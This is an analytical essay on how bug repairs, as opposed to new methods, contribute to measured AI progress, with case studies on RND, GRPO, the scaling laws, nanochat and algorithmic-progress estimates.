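Other projects introduce repairs and a new method together. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's Random Network Distillation (RND), a way to make agents explore. RND starts with a network whose random weights never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for each screen the agent sees. Its predictions are good for familiar screens and poor for new ones, so RND uses the prediction error as a bonus reward for visiting unfamiliar places.

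The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an agent must cross many rooms before it scores much. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports an average score of about 10,000 over nine large runs. An agent from 2016 had averaged around 3,700, and the average human score is 4,700.

The developers' favourite among the bugs whose repair improved the agent affected the return, which is the total future reward the agent tries to predict. An episodic return stops counting when the game ends, while a non-episodic return continues into the next game. The code accidentally set an array to zero, which made it treat the return from the game's own points as non-episodic. If the agent is about to lose its last life and could collect 100 points early in the next game, the correct return is zero. The faulty code includes those 100 points, so losing looks much less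 bad. The developers found the mistake only because the agent's predictions of future points rose and fell in a suspiciously regular pattern.

RND deliberately uses episodic returns for the game's points and non-episodic returns for the exploration bonus. Counting rewards from after the end of a game is therefore correct for the bonus but a bug for the points. One can tell the two cases apart only by knowing what the developers meant the calculation to do.

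OpenAI doesn't report how much any single bug affected the score, so nobody can tell how much of the 10,000 came from the repairs and how much from the new algorithm. Repairs to RND's own code are not gains over earlier methods, because they raised the score of a faulty RND to that of a correct one. Only the correct version shows how well the idea works.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested whether the idea carries over to other code by adding several exploration bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that explored only by making random moves did poorly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points. But an older bonus, based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar screens, matched the newer ones and reached 5,000 points. The study used RND's bonus without the other techniques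 from its paper, which were critical to its final performance. The results support exploration bonuses in general but suggest that RND's record depended on much more than its particular bonus.

### The length term in GRPO

Sometimes the disputed line is in the published formula as well as in the code. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm mentioned earlier, compares each answer with the rest of a group of G answers to the same question. If R is the reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage of answer i is

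Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. With some safeguards left out, the quantity that training tries to increase is

J = (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) · Σₜ Aᵢ · ρᵢₜ

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability the current model gives to token t of that answer, divided by the probability the model gave it when generating the answer. The disputed term, 1/|oᵢ|, gives every answer the same total weight regardless of length, so each token in a longer answer gets less weight.

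Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token carries a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Among right answers, short ones get stronger encouragement.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call dividing by length a bias, because it doesn't appear when they derive the gradient for maximising the average reward. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by about 4.1 if one of 16 answers is right, compared with 2 if half of them are.

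In their experiments, Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same but made wrong answers much shorter, so the benefit was mainly a saving in tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that the length term caused part of the steady growth in answer length that many researchers had taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO's averaging. That fits the explanation, though hard questions may also lead to answers that are both long and wrong.

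*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls Dr. GRPO "the repair". *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the averaging rule a design choice and shows that weighting every token equally has a bias of its own. If right answers average 200 tokens and wrong ones 600, equal weighting gives the wrong answers three times as much influence, relative to the right ones, as GRPO's rule does.

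Their experiments used two Qwen models and two sets of mathematics problems. Across the four combinations, equal weight per token gave the higher peak accuracy in three, while equal weight per answer gave the higher final accuracy in three. The largest gap in final accuracy was 2.7 points, which a change of random seed alone can produce in reinforcement learning. *Part I* (2025) found that token weighting worked better for models that had only been pretrained, while answer weighting usually worked better for models already tuned to follow instructions. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO also reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier.

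*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, includes the term 1/|oᵢ| in its formula. Code that divides by length is therefore a correct implementation of GRPO, and Dr. GRPO is a new method. If we called the formula a mistake because it falls short of its inventors' goal of maximising reward, we would have to call nearly every improvement a repair, since nearly every algorithm falls short of its inventors' ultimate goal in some way.

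The same division can be a bug in another program. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO derives. All five divided by the length of the answer, although the PPO formula, as the paper gives it, does not. Removing the division is a repair here because it makes the code match the formula. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers copied the division from pretraining code, where it is harmless because all blocks have the same length.

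### Why two scaling laws disagreed

Researchers can also run correct code and draw a wrong conclusion from it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for the best size of a language model with a given amount of compute, C. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different one, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it. If N is the best number of weights, then

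Kaplan: N ∝ C^0.73

Chinchilla: N ∝ C^0.50

Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text. With ten times the compute, the best model under Kaplan's rule is therefore 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text, while under the Chinchilla rule both increase by a factor of 3.2. The difference compounds with each further tenfold increase in compute, and after several it is very large.

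Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for all its models and read off the loss at intermediate points. The learning rate is still high at an early point, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. This makes short runs look worse than they are, and the best runs at small budgets are short. The best model for a small budget therefore seems smaller than it is, and the best size seems to grow too fast as the budget increases.

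Two later studies attribute most of the disagreement to other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of it to how Kaplan's group counted weights. They left out the embedding table, which makes up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. Suppose a small model has 20 million weights in its layers and 25 million in the table, and a larger one has 200 million and 50 million. The larger model is ten times the size of the smaller one if the tables are left out, but only 5.6 times the size if they are counted. When the researchers simulated the Chinchilla study using small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

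Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with real training runs and then removed three causes of the discrepancy one at a time. Kaplan's group had left out the computation in the network's last layer, which is closely related to the problem of counting weights. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. The optimizer's settings also needed separate tuning at each model size. With all three corrected, the results agreed well with the Chinchilla law. The learning-rate schedule mattered mainly because of the warm-up. Matching the later decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann's group had recommended, was not essential.

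Kaplan's group had described how it counted weights and what schedule it used, and its code matched that description. Correcting the scaling law therefore fixed an error but was not a repair in the sense used here. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on more text than its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla performed better with about the same training compute, and this gain did not depend on there being a bug in Gopher's training code.

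### Karpathy's automated tuning

A list of improvements can contain both fixes for oversights and new ideas. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent tune nanochat, his program for training a small language model cheaply. The agent tried changes to the training code and kept those that helped. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) describes some of its main discoveries and compares them to a senior engineer's code review checklist.

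One discovery concerned attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on every other token. Nanochat used QK-norm, which rescales the numbers used to compute attention scores so that they stay within a steady range, but it had no multiplier to spread the resulting scores out again, so attention was too diffuse. For example, if one relevant token has a score of 1 and nine others have a score of 0, the relevant token gets only 23 per cent of the attention after softmax. Multiplying the scores by 3 before softmax raises its share to 69 per cent.

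Another discovery was that the program applied no regularisation, such as weight decay, to the value embeddings, which are tables of weights. gu-log presents this as something Karpathy had been too busy to notice.

Nanochat's leaderboard ranks entries by how long they take to train a model that beats GPT-2's score on a collection of tests. RepoPilot's summary of the project lists the changes behind recent records. The fastest, set on 14 March 2026, is 1.65 hours. The table combines these changes with the agent's two discoveries.

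| Change | Kind of gain |
|---|---|
| Multiplier for QK-norm | A repair if Karpathy had meant to include one, otherwise a change of design |
| Regularisation of value embeddings | The same |
| Some arithmetic with 8-bit numbers | Faster computation, not better learning |
| Batches of about a million tokens | Tuning of an existing setting |
| A different dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix | Better data, which counts as algorithmic progress |

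All of these changes shorten the same training time, and the leaderboard labels two of its entries "autoresearch", the name of the automated tuning. A reader who sees only the times can't tell how much of the speedup came from fixing oversights. It is also harder to establish what the code was meant to do here than for compare_gan, because nanochat is not a copy of an earlier program, so engineers have no original to compare it with.

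The second question still helps distinguish a repair from a new method. A program that already has a suitable multiplier gains nothing from adding one, whereas better data could help many programs. The leaderboard applies part of this test. According to Mintlify, a new entry must be principled enough to work for models of different depths, not just for one size. This rule excludes some narrow tuning but not repairs, since a forgotten multiplier can weaken models of every size.

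### Which gains should count as progress?

One position is to count as progress every change that reduces the compute needed to reach a given score. Suppose a laboratory's faulty code needs 150 units of compute to reach that score. A repair reduces this to 100, and a new method then reduces it to 80. Together, the changes reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9, and the laboratory's customers benefit whether a saving comes from the repair or the new method. Counting this way also avoids arguments about what a programmer meant years ago.

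The other position is to count only new knowledge, which makes the gain 1.25 times, from 100 units to 80. A rival whose code was correct all along would gain the same 1.25 times from the new method and nothing from the repair. If every gain counts, a repair can look like progress where there has been none. Suppose a programmer introduces a bug in January and removes it in March. The March result improves on February's, but the code is only back where it was in December. To avoid this, anyone who counts repairs as gains also has to count new bugs as losses, but laboratories seldom know when they have introduced one.

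Counting only new knowledge also has a problem, because the discovery of a common mistake can be useful knowledge. When Unsloth and Hugging Face publicised the faulty averaging in gradient accumulation, programmers elsewhere could check their own code for it. But they learned how to implement the existing method, and those who had already implemented it correctly had nothing to gain.

Which position to take depends on what the count is for. Someone predicting the cost of one laboratory's next model should include repairs, because they reduce that cost just as a new algorithm does. Repairs should be left out where possible when the aim is to extend a trend in methods many years ahead. A repair can recover at most what was lost to the bug, so a laboratory that has just gained a third from fixing its code has no reason to expect another third next year.

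## How much of the field's measured progress could be repair?

No published study has measured how much of the field's progress comes from repairs. Existing estimates of algorithmic progress can't answer the question, because researchers work out how much of an improvement the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to better methods and data. A repair raises scores without extra compute, so its effect is counted together with the effects of new methods.

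### Progress by subtraction

The approach is older than today's language models. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 study by Grace that included chess and Go programs. Grace estimated how much stronger a program becomes when its hardware doubles in speed, and credited software with any improvement that faster hardware did not explain. In many of the areas she studied, the gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware.

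Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to language models. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has 2.65. They then describe each model by

capability = k · ln C + q

Here C is the training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and q is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. Across three generations of LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168.

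Suppose a laboratory's new model uses five times the training compute of its old one and scores 0.57 higher on the scale. The extra compute explains 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, and the remaining 0.30 is attributed to q. Since e^(0.30/0.168) is about 6, a researcher would conclude that the new methods need only a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability. The calculation is the same whether the laboratory invented a better optimizer or fixed a bug in its data loader.

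q also includes repairs to serving software and tests, because the capability figures come from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues took some of those scores from outside sources that ran different models with different scaffolds. They note that errors in a benchmark limit how high scores can go.

A bug could also distort k. The LLaMA 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two earlier generations. A lower k means that compute explains less of the progress and methods explain more, which raises the estimate of algorithmic progress from four or five times a year to 20 times. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs. A bug that harmed the larger models in a family more than the smaller ones would lower k, but there is no evidence that LLaMA 3.1 had one.

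### Estimates from 2 to 60 times a year

Researchers usually express the result as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects many such estimates and adds its author's own guess. The highest figure in the table below comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute.

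| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Selected innovations, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable model at each date | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues | The model with the highest q at each date | 9 (range 3–40) |
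| Epoch AI | All stages of training, a personal best guess | 10 (range 2–50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | All stages of training, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying this by a sixfold gain from algorithms gives a factor of 30, and algorithms account for 53 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a somewhat higher guess for the algorithmic share, perhaps 60 to 80 per cent.

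Some of the high estimates depend on inefficient models at the start of the comparison. Critics of the 60-fold figure object that it relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. The next model to reach the same level then seems to show enormous progress. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that were a normal month of progress, the yearly factor would be 5¹², or about 240 million. A serious bug in the earlier of two models would inflate the estimate in the same way.

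The programs that produce these estimates can have bugs too. Epoch AI mentions that the researcher Parker Whitfill found one in the code for *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Fixing it did not change the numbers much.

### Adding bugs to the equation

Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods and data. Bugs can be given a factor of their own:

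effective compute = C × A × b

A is the efficiency that the methods and data would have with correct code, and b is the fraction of that efficiency that remains after bugs. With no bugs, b is 1. If b is 0.67, the laboratory gets only as much from its compute as correct code would get from two-thirds of it. The subtraction method measures the product A × b and cannot separate the two.

A constant b lowers the level of effective compute but leaves its growth rate unchanged. The table shows three invented laboratories that keep C at 1 and improve their methods fourfold each year.

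| | Start | After one year | After two years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4×, then 4× |
| Bugs never fixed (b = 0.67) | 0.67 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 4×, then 4× |
| Bugs fixed in the first year | 0.67 | 4 | 16 | 6×, then 4× |

The laboratory that never fixes its bugs is always a third below the first one, but an outsider who measured only growth would rate the two equally. The laboratory that fixes its bugs seems to improve sixfold in the first year, but its methods improved only fourfold. The repair raised b from 0.67 to 1, which contributed the other factor of 1.5.

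Because these factors multiply, we divide the credit by taking logarithms: ln 6 = ln 4 + ln 1.5, or 1.79 = 1.39 + 0.41. The repair accounts for 0.41/1.79, or about 23 per cent, of that year's growth from algorithms. If compute had also grown fivefold, the repair would account for 12 per cent of the total growth.

Someone who mistook the whole sixfold gain for better methods would expect a 216-fold gain after three such years. The laboratory's actual gain would be 6 × 4 × 4, or 96-fold, and its progress would seem to have slowed even though its methods improved at the same rate throughout.

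Repairs can't multiply b, the share of compute not lost to bugs, by 1.5 every year for long, because b can't exceed 1. Ten years at that rate would multiply b by about 58, so the laboratory would have had to start with bugs that wasted more than 98 per cent of its compute. New code introduces new bugs, so repairs can still add to growth in many separate years, but over a decade most of those gains only make up for earlier losses.

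### What known innovations leave unexplained

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain that figure by retraining old and new network designs and measuring the differences. When its results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the innovations it covers account for a factor of 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

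Repairs may explain some of this gap. The estimate of 22,000 comes from published results, which include any losses to bugs in the original code. The later study trained the old designs in its own code, so those bugs could not have affected its measurements. If repairs explained the whole gap, they would account for about 19 per cent of the logarithmic gain, or a factor of 1.19 a year.

That figure is not a reliable upper limit. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could also account for the gap. The factor of 3,360 could be far off because it is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to models trained with about 10²². Whitfill has also argued that the method behind the 22,000 may overstate progress about tenfold. If so, the total would be about 2,200, which is less than the known innovations explain and would leave no gap for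 repairs to account for.

The study's innovations also include one correction of a mistake, the change from Kaplan's scaling law to the Chinchilla law. The study estimates that this change was worth a factor of 3.7, or 16 per cent of the explained logarithmic gain. As the last section argued, it was not a repair to code. The estimate assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

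Replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made by far the largest contribution, a factor of 352. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts seems to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

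A bug whose harm grows with scale could create the same illusion. In the experiments with repeated text described earlier, the clean recipe was 1.23 times as efficient as the faulty one for the smallest model and 1.49 times as efficient for the largest. If a laboratory fixed such a bug once and then trained larger models each year, its advantage over the old program would keep growing without any further improvement to the method.

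### Loss curves and benchmark scores

Comparing two measures of progress can narrow down where a repair might have happened. In December 2026, Anthropic published the pretraining loss of its models over time, in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins.

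IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives some of the article's figures for OpenAI's models. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models had a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

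A repair to pretraining code should normally lower the pretraining loss, so such repairs can't explain much of the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. The figures can't show whether some of the rise came from repairs to the reinforcement-learning code, the serving software or the tests, because those repairs don't affect the pretraining loss.

Loss curves have the advantage of not needing a grader to find and interpret an answer. Other faults can still distort them. In expert-choice routing, for example, information from later tokens can leak into the prediction and make the loss look too good. Laboratories also can't directly compare losses if they use different texts or tokenizers.

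Subtraction also requires knowing how much compute went into a model, which laboratories usually keep secret. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this total includes reinforcement learning.

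As with b, an error in C affects the growth rate only if the error changes over time. Suppose effective compute grew 30-fold in a year. An outsider who believed training compute had grown fivefold would attribute a factor of 6 to algorithms. If training compute had only doubled, the right factor would be 15. McCandlish says much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, but he doesn't separate repairs from new methods.

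### When a test changes in the middle of a trend

Correcting a test can create a jump in a chart even if progress was steady. If a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and its maintainers fix them before the 2026 model comes out, that model can earn points on tasks that earlier models could not have passed.

| | Old test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 40 | 50 |
| 2025 model | 48 | 60 |
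| 2026 model | 56 | 70 |

Plotting each model's score from the year of its release gives 40, 48 and 70, so the yearly gain appears to rise from 8 points to 22. When all three models are scored on the corrected test, the gain is 10 points each year.

The safest remedy is to run the old models on the corrected test, as Epoch AI did with the most important models when it changed its version of SWE-bench Verified. If an old model is no longer available, a researcher might try to adjust its score. The 2025 model scores 12 points higher on the corrected test, but adding 12 points to the 2024 model's score gives 52 instead of the correct 50. Multiplying by 60/48 gives 50, but only because the broken tasks lowered every score by the same proportion. No single adjustment could have corrected the old scores on Hugging Face's mathematics test, because the new grader raised some models' scores far more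 than others'.

An analyst can at least state which version of a test each score comes from. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* specifies version 1.1 of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and notes that one early score, for GPT-3.5, comes from an older analysis. Ho and colleagues' method could treat the old and corrected versions of a test as two benchmarks of different difficulty, if enough models had been scored on both.

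A repair to a model or a test normally raises scores once, while a lasting acceleration makes them rise faster from then on. With only a few data points, the two look alike. Ho and colleagues tested their program for detecting accelerations on synthetic data that contained none, and it still reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average.

In the program's analysis of real data, the best models improved about 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports nearly the same result. It also reports a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizon from October 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models trained with more reinforcement learning. Corrections to tests are unlikely to explain the acceleration, because they would have had to affect dozens of benchmarks and METR's separate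 tasks at about the same time, and then keep raising scores.

For earlier years, *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared growth rates before and after several dates. The rates differed markedly only when the dividing date was the start of 2017, and the researchers found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup. Their test could have missed smaller changes, and because it looked for changes in the growth rate, it was not designed to find the one-time rise that a repair would cause.

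### Can a one-line fix cause a sudden jump?

Some commentators argue that bugs could make AI progress abrupt. Neural networks can still work despite bugs, so a method impaired by a bug can pass for a mediocre one. The code that trains a network is also short, sometimes a few hundred lines, and the network learns most of its complexity from data, so a single line can make a large difference. Some past advances also took only a few lines, such as the shortcut connections that made very deep networks trainable. On this view, a system could be one corrected line away from a major capability without any sign of it in its scores.

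But the shortcut connection was a new method, so it shows that a small edit can have a large effect, not that bugs are holding back today's best systems. The evidence that repairs can have large effects comes from individual programs. One fix raised a robot model's success rate on a group of tasks from 0.4 to 53.2 per cent. The missing 1 in compare_gan may have stopped BigGAN-Deep from working at all. Such mistakes can also go unnoticed for years. One programmer describes finding two fairly obvious bugs, which no user had reported, in an optimisation library with more than 100 GitHub stars.

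In nearly all documented cases, though, the repair only brought a system up to a level that someone else in the field had already reached. A corrected compare_gan would at best match DeepMind's published BigGAN. The repaired supervised baseline in mathematics agreed with results from another library. The robot model could already do the tasks but had received the wrong instructions during the test.

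Progress at the frontier depends on the best system, and many teams write their own code. If each of five teams had an independent 30 per cent chance of crippling a new method with a bug, all five would fail only about once in 400 cases. Otherwise, at least one team would find that the method works, and any struggling team could infer that something was wrong with its own code. A shared library weakens this protection because one bug can affect every team. Secrecy also weakens it if only one laboratory knows about the method.

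The capability scale of Ho and colleagues can be used to estimate how large a bug would have to be for its repair to match a year of progress. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With a k of 0.168, a repair would have to be equivalent to a 26-fold increase in compute to produce that gain, which means the bug would have been wasting 96 per cent of the laboratory's compute. The values of k for the separate LLaMA families give factors from about 16 to 98. By the same calculation, fixing a bug that wasted half of the compute would move a laboratory forward by about two and a half months.

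Ho and colleagues also found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. The developer of the tenth would have needed a repair worth a factor of about 3.3 to catch up with the first. Such a repair would look like a sudden jump to anyone following only that company, but it would not move the frontier.

Large laboratories also have some warning of such bugs, because a run's loss may be higher than they predicted from smaller runs. But if the smaller runs had the same bug, and no one else had tried the method, the effect of fixing it could still surprise them.

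The argument is strongest for hidden capability. A laboratory that fixes a training bug can test the retrained model before releasing it, but a serving fix takes effect as soon as users install it, even on weights they downloaded months earlier. One such fix, to vLLM's code for Llama 4, raised a score by about three points. A larger hidden capability could appear just as suddenly, after the developer had finished its safety tests.

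A small gain can also have a large practical effect. A speech-recognition program that gets 10 per cent of words wrong may be too unreliable to use, while one that gets 5 per cent wrong may be useful. A repair that moved a model past such a threshold would seem like a large improvement to its users, but so would a new method or more compute that produced the same gain.

### The data that would separate repairs from methods

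An experiment on the roles of data and methods suggests how researchers could measure repairs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a published model recipe and a public set of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of recipes and texts from different years, which let them change the data while keeping the method fixed, and vice versa.

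To measure the effect of repairs, researchers could train an old recipe twice, once with the original program and once with a program that implements the recipe correctly, and then train a new recipe with correct code. Comparing the compute each run needs to reach the same loss would give one factor for the repair and another for the new recipe. Researchers would have to check the corrected program against the original description of the method to make sure it contains only repairs. To measure capability that bugs in serving software or tests had hidden, they would also need to run old weights with current serving software and corrected tests.

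Adding up the effects of known bugs would be a less reliable way to estimate how much progress was repair. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that multiplying the separate gains from the innovations it studied predicts a combined factor of 21.7, but together they gave only 7.9. The effects of repairs may overlap in the same way, and the known bugs are a skewed sample of all bugs.

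AI companies probably hold the most useful records. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results. Those results would help estimate how much progress was repair only if the companies also recorded which changes were repairs.

According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw some of Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI systems that help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Some of that help may consist of finding old bugs, which AI models can now do fairly well in simple programs. If so, that part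 of the acceleration should fade as the remaining bugs become rarer or harder to find.

Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the details of what was driving the speedup from METR's published report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A single figure for the combined effect of a year's repairs would reveal much less, since a rival could not learn from it which lines of code to change.
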